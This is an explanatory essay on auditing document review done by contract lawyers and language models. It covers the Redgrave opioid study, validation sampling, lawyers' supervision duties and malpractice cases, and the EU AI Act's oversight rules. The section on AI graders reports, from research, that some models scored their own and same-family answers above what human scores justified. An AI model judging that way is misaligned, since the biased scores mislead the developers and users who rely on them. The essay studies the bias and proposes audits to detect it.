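Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that lawyers first try the model's instructions on a small, varied set of documents and rewrite the instructions until the answers look right. They then run the model on a random sample that an expert has judged blind, and estimate its recall and precision. Whoever writes the instructions shouldn't see the expert's sample. If the results are good enough, the lawyers run the model on the whole collection. Testing first lets them learn how accurate the review is likely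 to be before paying for most of it, which is hard to do with contract lawyers. They have to test again if the model, the instructions or the documents change, and usually once more when the review ends.

Ahmadia and colleagues say about 1,000 documents are typically enough for the first test if responsive ones aren't too rare. But estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires a sample with about 385 *responsive* documents. If 7 per cent of the collection is responsive, the expert has to read about 5,500 documents to find that many.

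Lawyers can also review only the documents the software is unsure about. The tool described in Everlaw's *Am Law 100 Firm Slashed Doc Review Time by Two-Thirds With GenAI* sorts documents into yes, soft yes, soft no and no, so that lawyers can concentrate on the two soft groups. They won't see responsive documents that the model has wrongly marked no, so the audit needs to include that group too.

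### A language model against 24 reviewers

Redgrave, an American law firm, ran one of the most closely examined comparisons in 2026. It took 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid litigation and reviewed them all twice. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document counted only if it contained evidence about whether a company had followed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

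In one review, a lawyer spent about 18 hours using aiR, a language-model tool from the software company Relativity. In the other, 24 reviewers spent about 1,123 hours, and Relativity's older machine-learning software chose what they read first. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and marked 73 as responsive. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

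| | Recall | Precision | Marked responsive in sample | Expert agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88% (78–94) | 29% (23–35) | 224 | 64 |
| Older software and reviewers | 64% (52–75) | 39% (30–48) | 120 | 47 |

The model found more of the responsive documents but marked nearly twice as many in total. Across the whole collection it would have marked about 10,000, about 7,000 of them irrelevant. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98 per cent reduction in review hours, but that figure assumes nobody reads those 10,000 documents. At 50 an hour, reading them would take another 200 hours and reduce the saving to about 80 per cent.

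Relativity sells both tools and now uses the result to market the newer one. Keeling's account appears on Relativity's website. Cimplifi, a review vendor, also helped with the study. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant and calls the new tool "defensible".

Redgrave did share its data with two critics. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, objected that the two reviews had done different jobs. The model decided alone, but in the other review a document counted only if both the software and a reviewer had selected it. They recalculated recall with the same rule for both:

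| Who has to select a document | Language model | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 88% | 97% |
| Software and a reviewer | 60% | 64% |

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the model did no better than the older software. That is fair when a reviewer also has to agree, but less convincing when the software decides alone, because the older software had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Only about 9 per cent of those would have been responsive. Cormack and Grossman say that using the older software alone would probably cost too much to be proportionate.

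Their figures also show that most of the missed responsive documents were lost during human review. The older software had put about 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents in front of the reviewers, who rejected about 24 of them. If the same reviewers had checked the language model's selections, they would have removed many false alarms but also reduced recall from 88 to 60 per cent.

A reviewer can achieve high recall simply by marking many documents responsive. *Overlap* accounts for this by dividing the number of documents that both the expert and the reviewer marked responsive by the number that either marked responsive.

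| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Language model, counting marginal documents | 28% |
| Reviewers | 32% |
| Cormack and Grossman's learning software | 36% |
| Language model, stricter setting | 42% |

Cormack and Grossman had trained their own software on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, and it agreed with the expert more closely than the reviewers did. The language model's stricter setting agreed with the expert most closely, a result they don't discuss at length. With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, some of these differences could be due to chance. Low overlap is also normal, since pairs of professional reviewers in earlier studies overlapped by between 16 and 35 per cent.

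The evidence therefore supports replacing contract lawyers' first reading with either kind of software, at least for documents like these, but it doesn't show which kind is better. At 50 documents an hour, judging 2,000 takes about 40 hours, compared with 18 hours of lawyer time for aiR, but Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for heavy use. Redgrave has kept its instructions to the model confidential, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The opioid cases also attracted so much publicity that the results may not apply to an obscure dispute.

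### How the team's own check reported 100 per cent

The team of 24 reviewers checked its work in a standard way and reported that it had found all the responsive documents. The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron writes in *Gen AI TAR*, his critique of the study, that the team had sampled the documents it had set aside, but that this check could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The software had also learned from those mistaken rejections.

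A random sample of the whole collection avoids this blind spot, and Ahmadia and colleagues recommend one for reviews that combine several methods. The expert's sample of 1,000 was drawn this way and gave an estimated recall of 64 per cent.

Redgrave also went back to 151 documents that the expert had marked "not responsive" and the model had marked responsive, this time showing the expert the model's reasons. The expert changed ten to responsive and, Cameron reports, six more to borderline. If the ten changes were right, the blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12 per cent.

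Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people with AI. Cameron replies that nobody knows whether the model corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert judged the ten documents. Redgrave also didn't test whether the model's reasoning could have led the expert to abandon any "responsive" decisions. A firm could find out by giving a second expert a mixture of documents on which the first did and didn't change his decision, without the model's reasons. Until someone does, a lawyer who checks an AI's work should record a decision before reading its explanation.

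### Other comparisons

Most of the other published results also favour language models, but many come from companies that sell them. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, report that a language model achieved 96 per cent recall, against about 55 per cent for human reviewers. They cite *Beyond the Bar*, a Relativity publication, for these figures. Everlaw reports 85 per cent recall and 63 per cent precision for its own tool. The company says the tool matched or beat first-level reviewers in accuracy, but high accuracy is easy to achieve when most documents are irrelevant.

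Redgrave lawyers describe another test of aiR in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). They worked with a client and a vendor to choose 1,600 documents from an old case, then compared the tool's decisions with those of human reviewers. Recall was 83.9 per cent and precision 84.7 per cent, though the results varied with the type of document. Figures like these measure how closely a model matches the reviewers it is compared with, so they can't show that it is more accurate than they are.

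Another large gap comes from a different legal task, checking law firms' invoices against a client's billing rules. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) compared language models with lawyers and billing specialists. On individual invoice lines, the best models had an *F-score* of 81 per cent and the best group of people 43 per cent. The F-score combines recall and precision and is high only when both are. All the researchers worked for Onit, a legal software company. The models tested dated from early 2025 or before, so current models might do better still.

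### Different standards for people and software

Barnett and Godjevac complained in 2011 that lawyers judged software against an expert who knew the case well. They wanted lawyers to compare it instead with the professional review teams that did most of the reading and, in their view, rarely if ever met the expert's standard. Their employer stood to gain from this change, but the Redgrave results support them. The model missed 12 per cent of the responsive documents, while the 24 reviewers missed 36 per cent.

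A recent ruling treats software and human reviewers more equally by not requiring extra proof from the software. In an antitrust case, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that Relativity aiR would decide which documents were responsive and that people would check samples from each category. According to DLA Piper (2026), the plaintiffs asked for more evidence, including elusion estimates and error rates. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on 30 June 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* explains that she applied the rules the parties had already agreed on for older review software, and that her order doesn't bind other courts.

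According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the plaintiffs would have had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced, and this requirement applies to any method of review. The requirement is consistent, but it makes errors hard to challenge because the plaintiffs can't see the documents a review has missed.

Two days later, the same court reached the opposite result in a dispute between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber over older learning software. The two sides had not agreed what to disclose, and one had challenged the share of documents that the software marked responsive. The court ordered the side using the software to hand over a sample of "not responsive" documents from its training set, according to DISCO, a review-software company. A company that wants to see validation figures would do better to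 negotiate for them before the review starts.

Software still warrants some checks that people may not need, because a mistake in a model's instructions can affect every similar document in the collection, while a person's mistake affects only the documents that person reads. Suppose 1,000 emails refer to the discount scheme by a nickname, and 50 reviewers get 20 each. If 20 of the reviewers don't recognise the nickname, they miss 400 emails, but the other 30 find 600 and the lawyers learn what the nickname means. A model whose instructions don't cover the nickname might miss all 1,000.

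A random sample may not reveal the problem. If the collection contains 100,000 responsive documents, losing those 1,000 lowers recall by only one percentage point. The lawyers therefore need to read the missed documents in the sample as well as count them. They also need to sample separately by office, period and subject. They could also include a few documents they already know to be important and check whether the model finds them.

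However, repeated mistakes are easier to fix. Once the lawyers learn the nickname, they can add a sentence to the instructions and run the model again, whereas people would have to reread their batches. People also share mistakes, as when both Irish barristers in a pair misjudged the same document. It is reasonable to require the same recall from people and software, and to look harder for clusters of similar misses when software did the reading.

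### AI graders and the people who audit them

A developer can replace many of its raters with an *AI grader*, a model that scores other models' answers. People write the rubric, which serves the same purpose as a review protocol, and check some of the scores. This lets the developer grade far more answers, but it needs to know how often the grader is right.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI grader for research agents, which search the web and write reports. The grader splits an agent's work into individual claims and actions, then checks whether the agent's sources support each claim. On two public sets of claims with known answers, it was right 95.2 and 87.3 per cent of the time. Its error rate was more than twice as high on the second set, which consists of scientific claims. Developers should therefore test a grader on the kind of material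 it will grade.

Two people with fact-checking experience judged the records of 20 research tasks, about 8,800 items, for the parts of the system that had no answer key. Their kappa was 0.83, which is high, but it measures their agreement with each other, not the grader's agreement with them. They settled their differences, and the researchers used the resulting labels to improve the grader over three rounds. A good score on those same labels would therefore be weak evidence of how the grader performs on new tasks.

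The audit's 8,800 items also provide less evidence than 8,800 independent items would, because items from the same task can share a mistake. If the grader mishandles a kind of task that makes up 5 per cent of the total, a random sample of 20 tasks has a 36 per cent chance of including none of that kind. Checking a few items from each of 200 tasks would reveal more than checking hundreds from each of 20. The *RSI-Prime* audit covered only 400 records, and its auditors could see the AI's labels.

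An imperfect grader can still be useful. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge decides whether an agent has succeeded, and whether it did so for the right reasons. A model then turns the failures and lucky successes into lessons for later tasks. On a set of 500 software problems, the judge had to infer from the agent's record whether each attempt had worked, but the method still raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from 81.5 to 88.5 per cent. Song and colleagues warn, however, that an agent may apply a flawed lesson repeatedly. When they let lessons accumulate without merging or removing any, performance eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory.

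Some graders also favour their own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon collected human scores to separate this bias from real differences in quality. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, gave their own answers higher scores than the human scores justified, and favoured answers from other models in their own families. Newer graders may behave differently, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

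A high agreement rate can hide this bias. Suppose a grader compares 1,000 pairs of answers, one from its own developer's model and one from a rival's, and experts prefer each model's answer in 500 pairs. The grader agrees with the experts on 900 pairs, and 80 of its 100 mistakes favour its developer's model. That model then wins 560 comparisons instead of 500. An audit that reported only the 90 per cent agreement rate would miss the bias, so auditors should count the mistakes in each direction.

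Graders can also favor longer answers or whichever answer comes first. A developer can detect the order bias by grading each pair a second time with the order reversed. Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models gave answers that reflected much the same values, so a panel of AI graders could agree and still misjudge what many people want.

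### The work that remains for people

Barnett and Godjevac proposed in 2011 that software should handle the clear documents and people the ambiguous ones. Language models have made that division less obvious. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Tara Emory, who found that a language model generally did well on issues that called for nuanced reading but less well on issues with fixed rules, such as those that depended on a date or required a document to both mention a company and discuss a topic. A manager should test the model on each kind of document before deciding which ones people need to read.

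Software can suggest which documents are privileged, but people still check its suggestions. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats that check as part of the supervising lawyer's responsibility. People also have to check the summaries and timelines the same tools now produce for lawyers. Cameron points out that these have no yes-or-no answer key, and that a correct citation doesn't prove the model understood the document.

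AI developers likewise still need people to write rubrics, settle disputed cases and make the blind judgements that reveal a grader's mistakes. They also need many different people when the right answer depends on taste or values.

Auditing may take up most of the remaining hours. At 50 documents an hour, the Redgrave expert's sample of 1,000 would take 20 hours, slightly more than the 18 the lawyer spent using aiR. A sample of 5,500, large enough to estimate recall to within 5 points, would take 110 hours. A manager who budgets only for the lawyer's 18 hours won't know how much the review missed.

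## Who answers for a reviewer's mistakes

A lawyer has to answer for the result of a document review, whether contract lawyers or a language model read the documents first. American lawyers may delegate almost any task, even to people abroad who have never studied American law, but they remain responsible to the client and the court for the quality of the work. Judges have enforced this rule mainly by making clients suffer the consequences when nobody checked the work. AI raters and overseers work under much looser rules, and whether to adopt the lawyers' rule for them depends partly on how much it has achieved.

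### Delegating the work but not the responsibility

Each American state writes its own rules for lawyers, usually by adapting the Model Rules of the American Bar Association, the national professional body. Rule 5.1(b) requires a lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the other lawyer follows the professional rules. Rule 5.3(b) sets a similar duty for supervising assistants who aren't lawyers. A supervisor who made reasonable efforts hasn't broken either rule just because a reviewer missed an email. But Rule 1.1 requires the lawyer to serve the client competently, whoever does the work.

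The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2006-3 applied these principles to offshore work. It treats a lawyer licensed only in India as a nonlawyer. The New York lawyer has to set the scope of the work and vet the results. Before the work starts, the lawyer should look into any company that employs the assistant, get a résumé, check references and interview the assistant, by phone if necessary. During the assignment, the lawyer should keep in touch to make sure the assistant has understood it. The opinion also covers protecting the client's secrets, checking for conflicts of interest, billing fairly and getting the client's consent where necessary. A 2009 follow-up from the New York City Bar added that a firm "cannot abdicate responsibility" by relying on the foreign lawyers' own licences.

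The American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) takes much the same approach for the whole country. It calls outsourcing "salutary" because a small firm can use it to handle a case with more documents than its own staff could read. It also says that outsourced work often needs more care. A comment on Rule 5.1 refers to lawyers "in a firm", but the committee rejected the reading that a firm may therefore supervise outsiders less closely than its own staff.

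According to the ABA, a client who hires a firm implicitly agrees to let its staff see confidential papers, including temporary lawyers under close supervision. That agreement doesn't extend to lawyers who work for an outside company, so the firm needs the client's informed consent before sending them anything confidential.

The opinion's rules on billing are looser. A firm that bills a contract lawyer's time as legal work may add a profit margin if the total fee is reasonable, and it need not tell the client what the lawyer is paid. If it bills the lawyer's time as an expense, it may add only a share of its overheads to the cost unless the client agrees to more. So the reviewers who gossiped that their firm billed $180 for an hour that earned them $40 weren't necessarily describing misconduct.

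### What counts as reasonable supervision

Neither opinion sets an error rate or a sample size. One firm could check 50 documents from each reviewer's batch and another 500, and both could say they had made reasonable efforts. If the first firm tolerated two errors in its sample, about half of the reviewers who get 5 per cent of decisions wrong would pass.

Most of the specific checks concern people and premises. The ABA suggests that lawyers consider visiting the vendor, inspecting its computer security and perhaps asking how it disposes of its rubbish. It tells lawyers to oversee the work "adequately and appropriately", but doesn't explain how to find out how many decisions are wrong. Résumés are a poor substitute for measuring errors, since law students in Wang's experiment did only slightly better than library students. The North Carolina State Bar comes closer to measuring quality by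 advising lawyers to get a sample of the assistant's work before hiring. A firm could do this by giving applicants 200 documents that a senior lawyer had already judged.

Lawyers noticed at the time that the guidance on supervising offshore work was vague. Ham (2008), in *Ethical Considerations Relating to Outsourcing of Legal Services by Law Firms*, asked how anyone could directly supervise staff ten time zones away, and whether a video call was enough or the lawyer had to visit. He found no consensus, and observed that the most practical advice came from the offshore companies, which had an interest in encouraging the business. The City Bar had told lawyers to be "vigilant and creative" in supervising offshore work, a phrase that Prism Legal's *LPO Conference Ethical Issues* describes as undefined and of little help.

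Ham found the beginnings of a sliding scale. The City Bar's opinion links how much work a lawyer may delegate to how much supervision the lawyer provides. North Carolina's bar drafted a stricter opinion, then withdrew it for further study. Under that draft, a lawyer shouldn't use a foreign assistant at all if distance, language or time zones made adequate supervision impossible. An AI company could adopt the same rule for overseers and switch off an agent's riskier abilities at night if nobody qualified is awake to review their use.

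Neither bar association required firms to measure and report an error rate, though a regulator could do so without setting a number. There is a good argument against putting a number in an ethics rule. A sample of 300 might be plenty for a dispute over a late delivery but useless for finding a rare document in a fraud case, and firms might treat any official minimum as all they needed to do. The bar associations' opinions are also only advice. In *Outsourcing Overseas*, Hierschbiel (2008), a lawyer for Oregon's state bar, notes that the ABA's opinions don't bind lawyers there, though they help in interpreting similar rules.

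### The signature on the response

Federal Rule 26(g) requires the signature that certifies a reasonable inquiry. If a lawyer signs in breach of the rule without substantial justification, the judge *must* impose a sanction on the lawyer, the client or both. The sanction can include paying the costs the breach caused the other side.

The signature is a statement about the process, not about every decision, so a careful signer needs to know what the audits found.

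Judges can act only on failures that somebody discovers. In 2007, a witness in a patent trial between two chip companies, Qualcomm and Broadcom, mentioned emails that Qualcomm had not handed over. Qualcomm turned out to have withheld more than 46,000 documents. In 2008, a magistrate judge ordered Qualcomm to pay more than $8.5 million and referred six of its outside lawyers to the state bar. After a fuller hearing two years later, she decided not to sanction the lawyers because she found no bad faith, but Qualcomm still had to pay.

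Mistakes in handing over privileged documents come to light much more often, because the opponent has the documents. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, decided in Maryland in May 2008, the defendants had used about 70 search terms to look for privileged files and handed over 165 documents that they later wanted back. They had earlier abandoned a plan for an agreement that would have let them recover such documents. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm ruled that they had lost any privilege. They had not shown why they chose those terms, whether the people who chose them were qualified to do so, or whether anyone had sampled the results to see if the search worked.

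Congress softened the law that September with Federal Rule of Evidence 502. The e-discovery company CloudNine explains that before the rule, giving up privilege on one document often meant giving it up on every other document about the same subject. Under the new rule, an accidental disclosure in a federal case affects privilege only on the disclosed document. The company that disclosed it can keep that privilege too if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it.

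A firm still has to show what those steps were. In *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*, decided in West Virginia in 2010, a metals producer was fighting its insurers over a claim. A faulty search index caused its lawyers to hand over hundreds of privileged documents, including an email the insurers used to support an accusation of fraud. The two sides had agreed on how to return documents sent by mistake, but the court ruled that the producer had lost the privilege anyway. The index fault was an accident, but the lawyers could have found it by sampling the outgoing documents, and they had not done so.

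These two rulings come closer to requiring an audit than either ethics opinion does, though they also leave the sample size to the lawyers. Companies can avoid the argument with an order under Rule 502(d), which lets a federal judge decide in advance that disclosures in the case will not waive privilege. Such an order can apply however careless the review was. It saves money on checking, but the other side will still have read the documents.

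### J-M Manufacturing v. McDermott

A client harmed by a bad review can also sue its own lawyers. In June 2011 the pipe maker J-M Manufacturing sued the law firm McDermott Will & Emery for malpractice. The firm had defended it in a whistleblower case about allegedly defective pipes. pfavro's *Professional Malpractice for eDiscovery Shortcomings?* quotes J-M's original complaint, which alleged that the firm "did not thoroughly review" contract lawyers' privilege decisions. J-M said this led to the release of 3,900 privileged documents.

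J-M amended its complaint that July. According to the ABA Journal's *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers*, the amended complaint alleged that the contract lawyers had been negligent and that McDermott's lawyers had "negligently performed limited spot-checking" of their work. The complaint described the 3,900 documents as privileged or irrelevant. CloudNine's *Third Party Vendors Named in McDermott eDiscovery Malpractice Case* adds that it identified Navigant Consulting, Stratify and Hudson Legal as the outside companies involved.

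McDermott called the claims baseless. Its spokesperson said that J-M kept changing its story and couldn't identify the documents. The spokesperson also referred to "the contract lawyers that JM retained", whereas J-M said McDermott had hired the vendors. If a client tells its law firm to use a cheap review company, the client and the firm can each blame the other for a bad result. Under a comment the ABA added to Rule 5.3 in 2012, a lawyer whose client chooses the outside provider should ordinarily agree with the client on who will monitor it.

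J-M's own account includes several chances to catch the problem. CloudNine's *J-M Manufacturing Tries to Clawback Privileged Documents* describes a review of 250,000 records, drawn from a search of 1.3 million files. J-M says its first delivery to the government included privileged files, which it got back under an informal agreement. It then made a second delivery, assuming that McDermott and Stratify had screened it properly. In May 2010, about two months after J-M dismissed McDermott, lawyers for a whistleblower told J-M they had documents that looked privileged. J-M asked for 3,400 documents back. The lawyers refused, arguing that J-M had lost the privilege by not taking reasonable steps.

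If J-M's figures are right, 3,900 of 250,000 records, or about 1.6 per cent, were wrongly released. A random sample of 200 would have had a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.9844²⁰⁰), and a lawyer who knew the case could have read the sample in a day. This assumes that the lawyer would recognise a privileged document and that the sample was drawn from everything released. It doesn't show how McDermott carried out its checks.

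A later mistake suggests that better checking of the contract lawyers might not have been enough. In 2011, when J-M had a different law firm but the same vendor, Stratify released about 9,650 files without first showing them to any lawyer. About 500 were allegedly privileged. An audit of reviewers' decisions would have missed these files, because no reviewer had decided on them. Whoever signs for a review therefore needs to sample the files being released as well as those reviewers have marked.

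J-M's malpractice suit also made it awkward to ask for its documents back. In the suit, J-M had to argue that its lawyers had been careless, but to recover the documents it had to argue that it had taken reasonable precautions, and courts usually treat a lawyer's conduct as the client's own. CloudNine thought J-M might also struggle to prove any damage, since the whistleblower case had not yet gone to trial.

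Law360's *J-M Wants McDermott Malpractice Suit In State Court* reports that McDermott had the malpractice suit moved to federal court and that J-M then asked to move it back. The ABA Journal, CloudNine and Law360 accounts cover only this early stage and give no outcome. They contain J-M's allegations and McDermott's denials, so they don't show that a court found the spot-checking negligent.

Few clients have brought suits like this in public. Logikcull's *False certifications and phantom legal hold underlie Big Law malpractice suit* describes another, brought by a headset maker that had settled a case for $9 million, as a "very rare" public example. Logikcull sells software for this kind of work, so it has some reason to emphasise failures. Clients may settle with their lawyers privately, and most would be reluctant to publicise how their secrets got out. They also can't sue over a missed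 document if nobody learns it was missed.

### Is document review legal work?

Contract reviewers suing for overtime have raised the more basic question of whether their work counts as practising law. Federal law entitles most employees to extra pay after 40 hours a week but exempts lawyers who are practising law. David Lola, a contract lawyer in North Carolina, reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden Arps through a staffing agency at $25 an hour. He sued the firm and the agency in 2013. He said he only looked for set search terms, sorted documents into categories others had defined and drew black boxes over text to be redacted.

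The trial judge dismissed the case in 2014 and called such tasks "the bread and butter of much legal practice", according to Insurance Journal (2015). The appeals court reversed the dismissal the next year. OnLabor's *Engaged in the Practice of Law* quotes the court's conclusion that practising law in North Carolina requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". The court said that, by Lola's account, he had "provided services that a machine could have provided". The ABA Journal notes that the judges had to accept his allegations as true at that stage. They therefore did not decide whether he had in fact used any judgement.

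The case ended in December 2015 with a payment of $75,000, so no court decided that question. OnLabor describes the money as Lola's, but the ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio* reports that he shared it with two other reviewers.

Another contract lawyer, William Henig, lost a very similar case against the firm Quinn Emanuel. He had earned $35 an hour for two months in 2012 and reviewed more than 13,000 documents, according to Farrell Fritz's *In Parallel Case to Lola v. Skadden Arps*. He too asked for overtime, but he had tagged some documents as "key" and commented on whether others might be privileged. Law and the Workplace's *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work* (2016) explains that the court treated these tags and comments as proof of professional judgement.

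Law firms have reasons to describe document review differently depending on who does it. Calling it legal practice saves a firm from paying overtime to American lawyers, but could expose the firm to a charge of helping someone practise without a licence when the reviewer is an unlicensed worker in India. Under North Carolina's draft opinion, foreign assistants could review documents but not exercise independent legal judgement on a client's behalf.

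A manager who replaces judgement with detailed rules may make reviewers more consistent, but also makes their job look more like Lola's. Reviewers who only apply rules may stop reporting odd documents that the rules don't cover. A firm that wants them to escalate those documents is asking for judgement and should pay for it. Neither ruling reduces the supervising lawyer's responsibility. The lawyer must make reasonable efforts to supervise the reviewer, under Rule 5.1 if the reviewer is practising law and under Rule 5.3 if not.

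The court's comparison with a machine quickly became outdated. In 2015 a machine could find search terms, but current software can also suggest which documents are privileged, so it can do at least a first pass at the work that decided Henig's case.

### When the assistant is a language model

In July 2024 the ABA published Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI. It again relies on the duties of competence and supervision, and tells managing lawyers to set clear policies and train their staff. A lawyer who uses a tool's output without checking it may violate the duty of competence, though how much checking is required depends on the tool and the task.

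This opinion is a little more concrete about sampling than the 2008 one. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of contracts needn't read them all if someone has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading the originals, and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't say how large that set should be or how accurate the summaries must be. If the lawyer tests 30 contracts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

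The opinion is stricter about confidentiality. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the contract isn't enough, because the client has to understand the risk.

Chatbot users have no comparable protection when contractors read their conversations. One rater Dzieza interviewed had scored what looked like real chats from people practising their English. A company may mention this in its terms of service, but such a notice is much closer to the standard sentence that the ABA considers inadequate.

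### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making human oversight of AI a legal duty. Articles 14 and 26 of its AI Act require this oversight for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or judges whether people qualify for credit.

Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under the article, overseers also need to be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

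Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. Authority matters because an overseer who can spot a bad decision but not reverse it isn't much use.

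None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a law amending the Act came into force six days earlier. According to the law firm VdA, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery.

Like the bar associations, the EU regulates the conditions for supervision more closely than its results. Article 15 requires developers to state how accurate their system is, but no article requires a bank to state how many of the system's mistakes its overseers catch. A bank could appoint a trained, senior overseer with a stop button and keep perfect logs while that overseer approved almost everything.

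The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly accepted 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 per cent would get past both. The real benefit will be smaller, because separate checkers share some mistakes, as the Irish barristers did.

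The Act makes organisations responsible, not the individual overseer. A developer or user that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The overseer doesn't have to sign anything comparable to a Rule 26(g) certificate.

### Raters who work for a subcontractor

Articles 14 and 26 don't cover the people who rate a model's answers during training, because rating isn't oversight of a system in use. Article 10 requires the developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label their training data, but it sets no standard for the labellers. The chain of companies between a rater and a developer looks much like the one between a contract reviewer and a law firm, though the two differ mainly at the end.

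| | Contract reviewer | AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds and pays the worker | Staffing agency or review vendor | Intermediary such as Mercor |
| Does the worker know who the work is for? | Usually | Often not |
| Who signs for the finished work | A named lawyer on the case | Nobody has to |
| Who can discover a mistake | Auditors, the client and sometimes the opponent | The developer's auditors, or users long afterwards |
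| Who can punish it | A judge, the state bar or the client | The intermediary or the developer, under a contract |

Suppose an intermediary's team misreads a rubric and gives high scores to answers that state drug doses too confidently. The developer trains a model on those scores, and a user takes too much of a drug. The user would almost certainly complain to the developer, which chose to release the model. It would be nearly impossible to trace the harm to one rater, because the model learned from many thousands of scores and the developer ran its own tests afterwards.

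European law is moving towards the same answer. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, though it is much less clear whether a batch of ratings counts as a component.

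The developer could try to recover its losses from the intermediary, but only if their contract defines good work. A promise of "high-quality data" would be as hard to enforce as a duty to be vigilant and creative. The contract could instead require raters to agree with an expert who hasn't seen their ratings on 95 per cent of 400 randomly chosen items, a sample large enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 2 percentage points. It could also require the intermediary to record who rated each item and under which version of the rubric, so that the developer could find and redo the affected scores.

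A developer can also cause the mistakes it blames on its subcontractor. Ham cites a 1988 ABA opinion under which a law firm that uses a temporary lawyer must satisfy itself that the pay is high enough to expect competent work, even when an agency pays the lawyer. If AI developers had the same duty, they would have to ask what raters earn and how long they get for each task. A developer that pushes its subcontractor's price so low that raters have 40 seconds to check a long answer would share the blame for what they miss.

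### What a named supervisor would change

An AI company could copy Rule 26(g) by having one senior person sign for the quality of its ratings before training, or of its monitoring each quarter. The main benefit would be that the signer had a personal reason to ask for audits, and so would be more likely to insist on a random sample. For signing to do more than assign blame, that person would need the power to delay training or switch off an agent, as the AI Act's reference to authority implies.

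Much depends on what the person is liable for. Suppose supervisors had to pay for every serious event that their teams missed. A supervisor who thought only about cost would have a conversation read whenever

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the conversation is seriously harmful, d is the chance that anyone would discover a miss, L is the penalty and c is the cost of reading. If reading takes three minutes at $100 an hour, c is $5. With a penalty of $1 million and certain discovery, it would pay to read any conversation with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of serious harm. If 100 of 10 million conversations a month are seriously harmful, the average chance is 1 in 100,000, which is above that threshold, and reading them all would cost $50 million a month.

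If outsiders discovered only one miss in ten, the limit would rise to 1 in 20,000, and the supervisor would no longer pay to have an average conversation read. Liability therefore makes people careful about mistakes that others are likely to see. Random audits and planted test cases would help correct this by making misses more likely to be discovered.

The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms. A supervisor who is penalized for missing threats, but not for wrongly reporting innocent users to the police, will report too many people. The lawyers' rules partly avoid this problem because they penalize a failure to make reasonable efforts, not every error. An AI version of these rules could hold the supervisor responsible for skipping an audit or ignoring its result, but not for a single bad decision that got through a well-run process.

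A common objection is that liability produces paperwork instead of safety. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes, though presented as simplification, were "more cosmetic than real" and mostly bought time. This criticism is of the Act as a whole, but it easily extends to signatures. People who fear blame collect documents that will protect them. The ethics opinions show how this could happen, since a firm can fill a file with résumés, reference checks and confidentiality agreements without finding out whether a single decision was right.

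Some records are worth making, though. In *Victor Stanley*, the defendants lost partly because they couldn't show that anyone had tested their search. Checking a random sample and recording the results would have helped them in court and might have revealed the privileged documents in time. The Broiler Chicken order also requires a record for the other side, but an expert has to read 3,000 documents to complete it.

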